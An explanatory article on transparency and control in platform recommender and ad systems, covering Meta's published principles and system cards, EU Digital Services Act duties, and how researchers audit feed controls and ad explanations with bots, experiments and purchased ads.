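# Transparency and control as principles of platform AI governance, and how platforms' claims are tested

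## What platforms promise under "transparency and control"

Transparency and control are a principle of AI governance that large online platforms apply to the systems that select what people see. Transparency means that people should be able to find out that an AI system picked a post or ad for them, and why, while control means that they should be able to change what it picks or which data about them it uses. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the pair one of its five "pillars" of responsible AI in June 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. Other companies make similar promises under other headings, and since 2023 European law has required some of what they promise.

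Checking such promises requires a rough understanding of how the systems work and a close reading of what the companies wrote.

### How a platform chooses posts and ads

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or accounts a person sees. Meta describes the one behind Facebook's main feed in four steps. The system gathers new posts from the person's friends, Groups and followed Pages, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. For each post it uses thousands of "signals", such as the type of phone in use, how long the person tends to look at photos, or how many comments the post already has. More than 100 prediction models use these signals to estimate, for example, how likely the person is to comment on the post, share it or spend time on it. The system then combines the predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts the posts by it. Afterwards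 it adds posts from accounts the person does not follow, and then ads.

A common simplification treats the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(comment) + w₂ · P(share) + w₃ · P(long view) + …

Meta publishes the names of the main prediction models, grouped by how much the ranking tends to use them, but not the weights. The formula still explains why a control can lower posts' scores and seem to have no effect. Suppose someone presses "Show less" on a post about cars and the scores of car posts fall. Some will still appear if their other predictions are high, or if the person's friends have posted little else that day.

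Some inputs are explicit signals, which are deliberate feedback such as pressing "Not interested", and others are implicit signals, which are behaviour such as watching or skipping a video. The two can conflict. For example, a person may press "Not interested" on a cooking video and then watch the next three to the end. How useful the button is depends on how the platform weighs the two kinds of signal. Explicit signals can also be ambiguous. In a progress report on its responsible AI work, Meta (2023) gave the example of someone pressing "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible, which might mean they want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars.

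Platforms choose ads differently, through automatic auctions held each time a slot opens in someone's feed. An advertiser supplies the ad, a budget, a goal such as purchases and, often, a description of the audience. According to Meta's guidance for advertisers, the winner is the ad with the highest total value, which is roughly the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. Two people who both fit the advertiser's description can get different ads because the platform's estimates for them differ. Meta acknowledged that even neutral targeting choices can produce a skewed audience, because people's interests, their activity and competition between advertisers all affect delivery. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built a system for housing ads that measures who sees an ad and pushes that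 audience back towards the one the advertiser selected. In newer AI-mediated targeting, the advertiser sets few criteria or none and the model finds the audience, so an explanation of the ad can include little about the advertiser's choices.

### The statement of June 2021

Facebook (2021) published its five pillars on 22 June. Besides transparency and control, they are privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, and accountability and governance. The company said they were heavily influenced by two documents from 2019: the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group of the European Commission, and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

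Facebook borrowed selectively from the European guidelines and the OECD. It had no separate pillar for "human agency and oversight", one of the seven European requirements. The OECD asks that people affected by an AI system be able to understand the outcome and, if it harms them, to challenge it. Facebook adopted the goal of understanding but put the right to challenge under accountability, where it offered appeals against decisions on whether content stays up. The statement offers no appeal against the ranking of a post or the delivery of an ad.

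The transparency pillar has two parts. The first is that people should have more transparency and control around how Facebook collects and uses data about them. The second is about AI decisions. The company wrote that it was "striving" to be more open about when and how AI systems make decisions that affect users, to make such decisions easier to explain, and to let users know which controls are available to them. Read strictly, the last item commits the company to telling people about controls, but not to providing any particular control or making one effective. The statement also limited openness towards experts and regulators by specifying that discussions with them should protect privacy and not reveal trade secrets.

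The tools that Facebook named as evidence are more concrete than the principle:

- "Why am I seeing this?", a text behind posts and ads that gives reasons for showing them to a particular person. The version for ads is an ad explanation.
- Information about, and some control over, "off-Facebook activity", meaning data on what a person does on other companies' websites and apps.
- A list of favourite friends and Pages that influences the ranking of the feed.
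- A way to turn off AI-driven personalisation of the feed "altogether", a claim that has since become a matter of dispute.
- The Transparency Center, a website opened in May 2021, with information on how ranking works.
- Model cards, which are short standard documents describing a single AI model. Instagram aimed to have one for each of its models by the end of 2022.

Facebook hoped that internal documents such as model cards would one day feed automatically into the explanations users see. It called this work "still in its infancy".

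### From model cards to system cards

Several models together produce what a person sees on Instagram, so a document about one model tells them little. In 2022 Meta piloted a different format, the system card, which covers all the models behind one feature. The pilot covered how Instagram ranks its feed, and Popular Science's *Meta’s new ‘system cards’ make Instagram’s AI algorithm a little less mysterious* describes the animated slideshow Meta used to explain the ranking.

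Meta released the full set of system cards on 29 June 2023. *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) lists 14 cards for Facebook and eight for Instagram, each with the same four sections: an overview, the steps the system takes, the ways to customise the result, and the main prediction models. Meta showed only the ten most important models per system, arguing that too much technical detail can obscure more than it explains. That is a reasonable view of what most readers want, but it means the Facebook Feed card covers at most a tenth of that system's models.

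Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, described another limit in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023). Meta would withhold some of the signals it uses to find harmful content, because people could exploit them to get around its defences. He also extended "Why am I seeing this?" to reels, Meta's short videos, so that users would see how their earlier activity "may have informed" the models. That wording stops short of a faithful explanation, which would name the factors that actually produced the decision. An actionable explanation would tell a person which control would change the outcome. The 2021 pillar asked for decisions to be "more explainable" but did not specify whether that meant faithful or actionable explanations.

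Outside observers disagreed more about the release's timing than its content. Axios' *Meta to AI skeptics* (2023) described the release as an early effort to win trust while regulators were looking harder at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. But Meta faced a nearer deadline, because the EU's Digital Services Act began to bind its platforms in late August 2023. Clegg wrote that the research tools announced the same day as the release would help the company meet new transparency obligations.

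### What became of the teams

The 2021 statement relied on the work of named teams, including the Responsible Innovation team, which ran workshops to spot harms early and brought in outside experts. In September 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that Meta was breaking up this team of around two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, and planned to reassign most of them without guaranteeing everyone a new job.

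The other was the Responsible AI team, which wrote and tested much of the programme. In October 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Meta (2023) told the organisers that the five pillars had been "core" to its AI development for years and that it continued to invest in this team. On 18 November Reuters (2023) reported that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the move would bring them closer to core product development, which may be true. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that he saw some logic in the move, but also thought the team might have contributed too little to revenue. Whatever the reason, Meta no longer had the unit that had been responsible for the pillars across the company.

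Meta kept this wording for a while. In March 2024 Meta (2024) told a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales that the five pillars guided its work. In April 2024, its public *Responsible AI* page had a shorter version. The core values section kept the sentence about data but left out the one about AI decisions, and the page mentioned control over feeds only further down. A companion page, *System cards*, also linked the cards to transparency and control over a person's data.

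By September 2024, Meta was also addressing the principle to outside developers who build products on Llama, its family of downloadable language models. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) lists transparency and control among the considerations "core to Meta's approach", and its section of best practices tells developers what they "should consider". They should warn users of a system's limits and never imply that a chatbot is human. Controls "could include" letting a user choose between several outputs or edit them. The section does not mention people who scroll through a feed, and it assigns the duties to developers rather than to Meta.

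### Meta's wording in 2026

Meta's recent corporate statements list different principles. Its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* has four pillars, one of which is to "operate transparently and sustainably". For glasses and headsets, *Innovative by nature. Responsible by design* sets out the principles "Never surprise people" and "Provide controls that matter", and adds that the company will not offer controls for everything. None of these statements withdraws the 2021 pillar, but Meta's pages about particular controls are a better guide to what it promises today.

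Meta's *User Control* page, which the company updated on 2 March 2026, has the fullest list of controls. It describes about twenty, from hiding posts that contain chosen words to viewing a feed in reverse chronological order. It leaves out ad and privacy controls, such as Meta's "See less" setting for ad topics. Meta adds that availability varies by region and device.

Meta still publishes its system cards, and the number on its index page, *Our approach to explaining ranking*, has grown to 30. The upkeep is uneven. Meta revised the *Facebook Reels AI system* card in June 2026. In the *Facebook Search AI system* card, dated 1 April 2026, the description of what the system automatically does is an unfilled template placeholder, "[describe how the system works]". The steps are listed underneath, so readers lose little, but the error suggests that nobody read the published card closely.

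Platforms make their boldest promises about their newest type of control. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) presented "Your Algorithm", an AI-written list of a user's predicted interests that the user can edit. It launched for reels in December 2025 and expanded to all of Instagram in June 2026. Facebook's version now accepts requests in plain language, and *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's promise that recommendations will then update in real time.

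### How other companies put it

The meanings of "transparency" and "control" vary. Transparency is one of Microsoft's six AI principles. In the company's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022, it covers making systems intelligible to the people who rely on them and disclosing that someone is dealing with an AI. Control appears under accountability, where it means oversight by the people responsible for running a system, rather than a user's power to change what the system shows them.

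Google's first AI Principles, from June 2018, came closer to Meta's pillar. Google promised "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data" and, in a separate principle, opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations and appeal. By qualifying these promises with "appropriate" and "relevant", Google left itself to judge how much to provide. In February 2025 it replaced the list with a shorter one that keeps human oversight and feedback mechanisms but drops the sentence about explanations and appeal.

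TikTok has tended to make its promises through individual features. In December 2022 it introduced "Why this video" to explain its recommendations. In March 2023 it added a button that refreshes the main feed, and told users they would then see videos as if they had just signed up. This promise is more exact than anything in the general principles of Meta, Microsoft or Google, since anyone can compare a refreshed account with a new one.

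### Promises that became law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets transparency, user-choice and audit duties for online platforms. Five of its articles bear directly on transparency and control:

- Article 25 forbids platforms to build interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely, which is what designers call dark patterns.
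- Article 26 requires every ad to be recognisable as one, to name who is behind it and who paid, and to give direct access to the main parameters that determined who sees it and, where applicable, to the way of changing them.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them, and to make a choice between such options easy to reach from the feed itself.
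- Article 37 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.
- Article 38 requires the same very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to infer someone's interests, behaviour or traits.

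Three of the tools that Facebook listed in 2021 as signs of good will now have counterparts in EU law. These are the explanation of ads, the account of how ranking works and the feed without personalisation. Buttons such as "Not interested" have less legal backing, since no article specifies how strongly they must act. Article 27 requires the platform to describe the option, and Article 25 might apply to a button that misled people about its effect, but not where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice.

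In the United States, a lawsuit has similarly turned a platform's offer into an obligation. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 29 state attorneys general that it protected teenagers too little. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that, as part of the settlement, American teenagers can opt out of recommendations from December and see only posts from accounts they follow, in order of posting. Clegg had offered Instagram users a chronological feed as a convenience in 2023, but for these teenagers it is now a term of a legal agreement, and the attorneys general have standing to complain if Meta fails to provide it.

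### From a principle to something testable

No experiment can show that a company is not "striving". To test anything, a researcher has to work down from the principle to a statement that observation could contradict. "Your Algorithm" makes a convenient example:

1. **Principle.** People should have control over how AI systems choose what they see.
2. **Mechanism.** Instagram offers a list of topics that a person can edit.
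3. **Help-page wording.** Instagram tells users that after a change "your recommendations update everywhere: across Feed, Reels, and Explore".
4. **Observable prediction.** If someone asks for less content about running, running posts will make up a smaller share of the recommendations in all three places than they would have done without the request.

In the final step, the researcher has to decide what counts as a post about running, how long to wait, and how to estimate what the person would have seen otherwise, because Instagram never specified these. Instagram also didn't specify the size of the change, so a drop from 20% of posts to 19% would satisfy the wording, though hardly anyone would notice it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that on Facebook a newly added topic gets extra weight only for a limited period, so a test on the first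 day and another a month later could give different results and both be correct.

How much a test can establish therefore depends on the wording of the claim being tested. Meta's pages include aspirations, hedged promises and definite promises.

| Source and subject | Wording | Kind of promise | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, the 2021 pillar | "striving to be more transparent" | Aspiration | Only evidence about the company's efforts |
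| Meta, controls in system cards | "possibly impact the way the system delivers content" | Hedged | No single result |
| Meta, "Not interested" | systems "take into account that feedback" | Hedged | Proof that the feedback goes unused |
| Meta, "Show less" | "temporarily decrease its ranking score" | Definite, about a hidden number | Internal records of the score |
| Meta, hiding a post with the X | "deliver fewer posts like it in the future" | Definite | Similar posts arriving as often as without the press |
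| Hutchinson, quoting Facebook on plain-language requests | "your recommendations will update in real time" | Definite, with a time | Recommendations that change only much later, or never |

Meta's promise about "Show less" is definite but hard to test, because it concerns a score that only Meta can see. An outsider who finds no change in the feed has learned something useful about the button but hasn't shown that the promise is false. Meta's descriptions of the button also differ in scope. According to Meta's ranking page, "Show more" raises the score of a post "and posts like it", while "Show less" lowers only "its" score. In the 2023 announcement of the system cards, Meta wrote that "Show less" also lowers the score of similar content, which is the claim a researcher tests by counting similar posts.

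Explanations can be tested in the same way. If "Why am I seeing this?" lists a person's interest in running as the reason for a reel, and the explanation is faithful, the reel would have been less likely to appear without that interest. An explanation that past activity "may have" played a part gives a weaker prediction, as does a hedged promise about a button. A failed test is evidence against the help-page sentence and the mechanism behind it, but not against the principle. This is one reason a company can keep a principle for years while the tools under it change or stop working.

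## How researchers test whether a control or an explanation works

Whether a control works involves several questions, and researchers need more than one method to answer them all. For example, a setting for requesting fewer alcohol ads may be so hard to find that few people use it. Those who do may see no change, or may see alcohol ads halve for a week and then rise again.

| Question | What would answer it | Methods that suit it |
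|---|---|---|
| Does the control or explanation exist? | Finding it in the product where the help page puts it | Document analysis, inspecting the app |
| Can people find and understand it? | People completing a task and correctly describing what the setting does | Usability study |
| Does it change the output? | A difference between users of the control and a comparable group of non-users | Sock-puppet accounts, randomised experiment |
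| By how much? | An estimate of that difference with a margin of error | Randomised experiment with enough people |
| Does the change last? | The same measurement again after weeks or months | Repeated bot runs, browser extensions |
| Is the explanation true? | A comparison with factors that researchers know led to the decision | Researchers buying their own ads |

### From fake job applicants to fake users

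The word "audit" here comes from social science rather than accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs that differ only in a name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing something similar to online platforms, and described five designs:

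- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. Companies rarely allow this, and reading may not settle much. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they saw, or collect records of their normal use. Memory is unreliable, and because the researchers change nothing, they can't easily tell what caused a pattern.
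- In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform many requests and stores the answers. This suits public information, but it too lacks random assignment.
- In a sock puppet audit, scripts impersonate users, which gives researchers close control over the input but requires them to feed the platform false data.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans do what the scripts would have done.

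Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, and expected legal problems to make sock puppets impractical in many important cases. Researchers have used sock puppets anyway, including in several audits of TikTok.

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts that scrolled through TikTok's main feed at the same time, from the same computer. Both accounts in a pair scrolled past the same number of posts and viewed each for the same number of seconds, but one also did something extra, such as liking certain posts. If the two feeds then differed by more than chance would explain, the researchers could attribute the difference to that action. The same design can test a "Not interested" button, but it can't show whether an ordinary person would find the button or how much one press counts against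 years of viewing history.

### Noise, controls and baselines

Two accounts that behave identically don't get identical feeds. A common measure of the overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A researcher can test a button by pressing it on one account, leaving a matching account alone and comparing the hashtags on the videos each is shown. To interpret the result, the researcher needs to know how similar the videos would be if neither button were pressed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, where two videos with ten different hashtags between them, two of them shared, count as 20% similar. For two accounts with the same settings and behaviour, the average similarity between pairs of videos was about 10%. Across all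 the control accounts that shared a setup, the average was 11% and the range was 2% to 28%. A similarity of 10% after pressing the button would therefore be normal even if the button did nothing.

Control accounts also help researchers separate personalisation from drift, meaning changes in a feed that occur even when the user expresses no preference. Researchers often treat a fall in the popularity of recommended videos as a sign of personalisation, because a feed that fits someone's tastes should contain more niche material. In the 2025 tests, the play counts of videos shown to control accounts fell too, by between 18% and 66% from the first 125 videos to the last 125. Without these accounts, the team might have attributed the whole fall in the other test accounts to likes or viewing time.

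In tests with real people, researchers also need a baseline, a record of what each person saw before the test. People tend to press "See less" when they are seeing the most unwelcome ads, and the number would often have fallen the next week anyway. Researchers who only compared the numbers before and after would wrongly attribute that fall to the button.

### Experiments and records from real people

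In a randomised experiment, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each to use the setting or leave it alone, and compare what the two groups then see. Random assignment matters because people who choose to press "See less" differ from those who don't, if only because they saw more of the topic to begin with. Even with random assignment, someone who has asked for fewer alcohol ads may also start scrolling past them faster, and that implicit signal could cause a drop that looks like the effect of the setting. The person sees fewer alcohol ads either way, but a researcher testing the company's claim about the button needs to know which signal caused the drop.

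Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate data. A browser extension can record the ads or posts that load on a volunteer's screen, which avoids the memory errors that affect surveys. Volunteers can also request their own files from a platform under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and give them to researchers. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues studied real TikTok watch histories and found, as Mosnar and colleagues summarise it, that people don't watch most videos to the end. Donated records show the system as people really use it, but they can't show what effect a control had unless researchers also assign some people to use it. Desktop extensions also miss activity in phone apps.

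An ordinary algorithm audit varies the input and studies the output. A sociotechnical audit also varies what people see and studies how they respond, treating them as part of the system under test. It could find, for instance, that alcohol ads did decrease, but by too little for anyone to notice. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits Lam and colleagues with introducing the method and notes that engaging many participants takes a lot of time and money.

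### How many ads a test needs

Suppose that alcohol ads make up 12% of the ads people see, and that the setting really cuts this to 6%. (The rates are invented.) Researchers want a 5% significance level, meaning that a useless setting would pass the test only one time in twenty. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect the real fall four times in five. If every ad were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be

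n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353 ads.

But ads shown to the same person tend to be alike. Someone the platform has marked as a wine buyer will see many alcohol ads and a teetotaller will see few, so a second ad from the same person adds less information than an ad from someone new. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of ads per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ads. With 7 ads per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, so the researchers now need about 776 ads per group, or 111 people.

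Collecting more ads from each person has a limited effect on how many people the study needs. With 70 ads each instead of 7, it still needs 75 people per group, and no number of ads per person would bring that below 71. Small effects also require large groups. To detect a fall from 12% to 10% with 7 ads each, the researchers would need about 1,200 people per group.

A null result is weak evidence against a control unless the study was likely to detect a real effect. With only 30 people per group, the same test would miss a true halving of alcohol ads about two times in three.

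Clustering also affects tests that use bots. In the 2025 TikTok tests, each account watched up to 1,000 videos over four sessions, but most scenarios used only one pair of accounts. If the correlation between videos shown to the same account were 0.2, a thousand of them would provide about as much information as five independent videos. Nobody knows the true correlation, and researchers can't estimate it from one account per condition. The team repeated some scenarios with new accounts and found no significant differences, which is somewhat reassuring.

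### Checking an explanation against a known answer

An outsider normally can't tell whether "Why am I seeing this ad?" gives the real reason, because only the advertiser and the platform know how the ad was targeted. Researchers can test the explanation by buying an ad, choosing its audience, and comparing their targeting criteria with the explanation recipients get. A team did this with Facebook in 2018. According to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, an explanation that leaves out the decisive attribute gives people a wrong idea of how advertisers target them, and could let a malicious advertiser hide a sensitive criterion behind a common one.

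Of the tests outsiders can run, this one comes closest to checking against a known correct answer, but that answer is incomplete. Researchers know which audience they selected, but not why the platform's model picked one person in that audience over another. They can therefore check less when the advertiser specifies less.

### Whether people can find and understand the control

In a usability study, researchers give people a task, such as stopping ads from a certain advertiser, and record whether they manage it, how many clicks it takes and what they think the setting does. Hana Habib of Carnegie Mellon University led such research on Facebook's ad controls in 2022. *Less is Not More* (Im, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controls met some of people's needs, especially over ad content, advertisers and the information used in targeting. But many users didn't know the controls existed,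 and participants struggled to find the page that holds most of them because it is separate from what people normally do on Facebook.

Im and colleagues then tested a remedy, a browser extension that changed how Facebook looked for 110 participants, each using their own account. The extension put ad controls either in the menu on each ad or in a panel at the top of the feed, and linked either to general settings pages or straight to the specific setting. The hardest task was to find which advertisers used lists of people to target ads. The panel with direct links raised the share of people who succeeded from 22.7% to 63.6%. The participants were split among four designs and Facebook's own interface, so these figures probably represent 5 and 14 people out of about 22. The improvement is very likely real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14 to 68 percentage points.

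Participants preferred the controls in the ads' menus, although more of them succeeded with the panel. Some who found a setting still didn't understand what it did. Tasks like these probably make a platform's controls seem easier to use than they are, since the instructions alert participants to a setting they might never have looked for at home.

Success is hard to define. *Evaluating the Usability of Privacy Choice Mechanisms* (Habib and Cranor, 2022) breaks usability into seven aspects: people's needs, the ability and effort a choice demands, awareness, comprehension, sentiment, whether people can reverse a decision, and whether the design nudges them. Behaviour alone can mislead. If more people accept a redesigned consent screen, they may like it better or the company may have tricked them, as an article in Communications of the ACM points out. Similarly, people may use "See less" more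 often because they have found the button or because the ads have got worse.

These studies also go out of date quickly. Researchers at the University of Chicago examined ad settings on 23 platforms and tested eight of the apps with users. The interfaces often changed without warning, and the team had to rescan them every few weeks.

In document analysis, which needs no participants, researchers collect policies, help pages and settings and code them against a fixed list of questions. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites*, by Habib, Zou and colleagues, used this method to study privacy controls on a stratified sample of English-language sites. The method can show that a promised option is missing or that a page is unfinished, such as the system card for Facebook Search, which had an unfilled placeholder. It can't show whether a control has any effect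 when used. Assurance audits, in which accounting firms review a company's procedures, share some of this weakness because they depend largely on documents and interviews.

### The attempt to repeat the TikTok audits

Boeker and Urman collected their data in the summer of 2021 and warned that their findings might hold only briefly because TikTok keeps changing its algorithm. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat that study and a 2024 one by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues. The attempt took about nine person-months.

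The old experiments could not simply be run again. One team's published code lacked essential parts, such as the description of its database, and the link to the other team's code did not work. The papers omitted details such as how long a bot should watch each video. Boeker and Urman had given some bots an interest in a sports event that was long over by 2025. In some of the older setups, the bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the rest, which may have led TikTok to infer that they were not interested in those videos.

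TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an ad and one in twenty was a livestream. The structure of the web page changed several times during the study, which broke the bots. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so fast that the team gave up on running the audit there.

So the team rewrote the code, updated the interests and corrected the viewing times. Most of the results then came out differently:

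| Finding | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra effect | More effect, clearest at four times the video's length |
| Average similarity of twin accounts' feeds | 35% | About 10% |
| Share of videos that match the account's interests | 30% to 50% | About 36% |

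The study can't establish that TikTok had shifted weight from explicit signals to implicit ones, partly because TikTok may never have registered the bots' follows. That could explain why following looked weak in 2025. When the team later requested the bots' data from TikTok under the GDPR, the viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. The team also reports that accounts that liked videos on chosen topics were shown fewer of them at first, and more only after about 1,000 videos. If TikTok ignored the likes, something else caused that pattern.

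The choice of measure mattered almost as much. Watching had the most influence when judged by hashtags, but random likes and follows had the most when judged by popularity. Play counts fell by 67% for accounts that liked and followed at random, compared with 18% for their controls. They fell by only 2% for accounts that watched random videos longer, compared with 38% for their controls. Accounts in other countries looked very different from the American ones under a strict measure of hashtag similarity, but fairly similar under a looser one.

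A one-off audit therefore shows how a control performed on one date, through one interface and by one measure. If one team finds in 2022 that a button has little effect and another finds in 2025 that it has a large one, the platform may have improved the button, or the second team may have used the app instead of the website. To find out which, researchers have to run the same code repeatedly and keep the videos it encounters. Mosnar and colleagues released their code and data for this purpose and call for audits that run over long periods and on several platforms. Auditors can also make a GDPR request like theirs, which is an easy way to check whether the platform recorded a button press before concluding that it ignored one.

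### Control against realism

Researchers who test with bots can hold everything constant except one press of a button, but a bot watches in a way that no person does and usually starts with an empty history. Tests with volunteers are more realistic because volunteers have real histories and habits, but these vary so much that the tests need large samples.

Several teams have tried to get more of both. Account cloning starts test accounts with a copied viewing history. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) ran a bot inside TikTok's Android app. The bot scores each video by how closely it matches a chosen topic and mood, and learns by trial and error which actions bring more matching videos. In one experiment, it got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental health content as in a control run. This shows how far a user's actions can shift the feed, but not how often ordinary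 users get such a feed, since few people pursue a topic so single-mindedly. The same tool could also test a control, by checking whether skipping videos on a topic is enough to remove it from the feed.

Chen and colleagues instead use a language model to invent people with schedules and browsing histories. A user who suspects that age affects the ads can create versions of one persona that differ mainly in age, load their data into a browser and compare the results. Very different personas got significantly different ads, while similar ones got consistent ads. The system recognised ads with 96.5% accuracy on a set of 805. Its weak point is judging which age or income group each ad is aimed at, which a language model also does. Expert reviewers noticed some stereotyping in the personas, and if the model applies the same stereotypes when it judges the ads, the tool may confirm a suspicion too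 easily.

### Terms of service and access

Legal and professional risks often determine which method researchers choose. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote in 2014, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and a website's operator could largely define what that meant. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. This legal risk was a large part of the case for crowdsourcing, because people paid to do the same searches were unlikely to break the law. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must not violate a platform's terms, so results obtained by doing so could be unpublishable.

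Later teams have dealt with platforms' terms of service in different ways. Boeker and Urman read TikTok's terms as banning scraping only for commercial purposes, so they saw no violation. Mosnar and colleagues accepted that their bots might break the terms but argued that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks in the EU. That argument applies more clearly to a study of how harmful material spreads than to a test of whether "Not interested" reduces cooking videos.

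A legal right to run a bot doesn't stop a platform from banning it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits. Regulators would have to distinguish disruption from routine defence against spam, which can be hard, as the TikTok bans show. Mosnar and colleagues found that their own equipment may have caused the bans, because some of the proxy servers meant to place the bots in a given country were somewhere else.

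## "Why am I seeing this ad?" and the first audits of its answers

Facebook added its "Why am I seeing this ad?" button in 2014, when advertisers could choose their audiences using long lists of attributes. Researchers bought ads in 2018 to test the button's answers, and also described how Facebook put those answers together.

### How Facebook produced an explanation

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides the delivery of a Facebook ad into three steps. First, Facebook inferred attributes about each user, such as "new mover" or an interest in photography, from likes, clicks and browsing on other sites. In the United States it offered advertisers 614 ready-made attributes of its own and 507 from outside sources, nearly all of them data brokers, companies that compile and sell records of people's purchases, incomes and homes.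 The advertiser then combined attributes to define an audience, or uploaded a list of email addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match to accounts. Finally, an auction determined which ads each eligible person saw.

The button's explanations covered only how the advertiser had targeted the ad. Facebook's template opened with a definite reason, for instance that Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, and often gave the source of the information, such as pages the person had liked. In 76% of the explanations the team collected, Facebook then added that there "may be other reasons", including that the advertiser wanted to reach people of a certain age and gender in a certain place. The explanations left out the auction, so people learned why they were eligible for an ad but not why they were shown it instead of others.

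### Correct, complete and faithful

Suppose a lender advertises a loan to people who are interested in both football and gambling and have recently moved house. Andreou and colleagues call an explanation of the ad complete if it lists every attribute that the advertiser chose and that Facebook holds about the recipient. It is correct if the advertiser chose everything it mentions, including anything after "may". It is incorrect if it presents as definite a reason the advertiser never chose, and misleading if such a reason appears only in the "may" part.

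| What the recipient reads | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender wants people who like football and gambling and have just moved | Yes | Yes |
| The lender wants people who like football | Yes | No |
| The lender wants people who like football, and may want people who live near Leeds | Misleading | No |
| The lender wants people who like tennis | Incorrect | No |

A faithful explanation would also cover Facebook's part in the decision (its predictions and the auction), so even the explanation in the top row is faithful only to the lender's part. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) derive a similar standard, which they call accuracy, from Article 26 of the Digital Services Act. Under this standard, an explanation should include every reason that materially contributed to the ad's delivery and leave out any attribute that had no influence.

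The explanation in the row that mentions only football is true, and it passes a counterfactual test, since a person without that interest would not have received the ad. But a person without an interest in gambling would not have received it either, and the explanation omits that interest, which most recipients would probably rather know about.

### Buying ads to learn the answer

Andreou and colleagues built a Chrome extension that recorded every ad its users saw on Facebook and the explanation for each. They recruited 35 people, mostly through co-workers and family, and collected 26,173 different ads over five months. Facebook never asserted more than one targeting attribute in an explanation. That looked suspicious because Facebook let advertisers combine many, but the team could not tell from other companies' ads how many those companies had chosen.

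So the researchers ran their own ads, which were bland suggestions to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. It was hard to get an ad shown to 35 particular volunteers, so the researchers bid €25 per thousand views when Facebook suggested €7 to €8, targeted the city of about 150,000 people where most of the volunteers lived, and chose attributes they knew the volunteers had. For some campaigns they uploaded a list of the volunteers, padded with thousands of public voter records or French phone numbers, because Facebook often failed to deliver ads to audiences of fewer than 20 people.

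Of the team's 135 ad campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. The team collected 254 explanations of these ads from 14 volunteers and could compare them with the targeting it had chosen.

In 79 of the campaigns the team required two or three attributes at once. Every recipient had all of them, and Facebook never showed more than one. The choice between them followed a pattern:

- Between attributes of the same type, Facebook showed the more common one. This held in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned video games.
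- Between types, demographic attributes came first, then interests, then uploaded lists, then behaviour.
- The order in which the advertiser entered the attributes made no difference.
- When the team excluded people with an attribute, in three campaigns, the explanations never mentioned the exclusion.

The researchers say their results suggest the rule about common attributes but do not prove it. The evidence for the order of types is uneven, because 36 of the 61 campaigns it comes from compared interests with an uploaded list and only four compared a list with behaviour.

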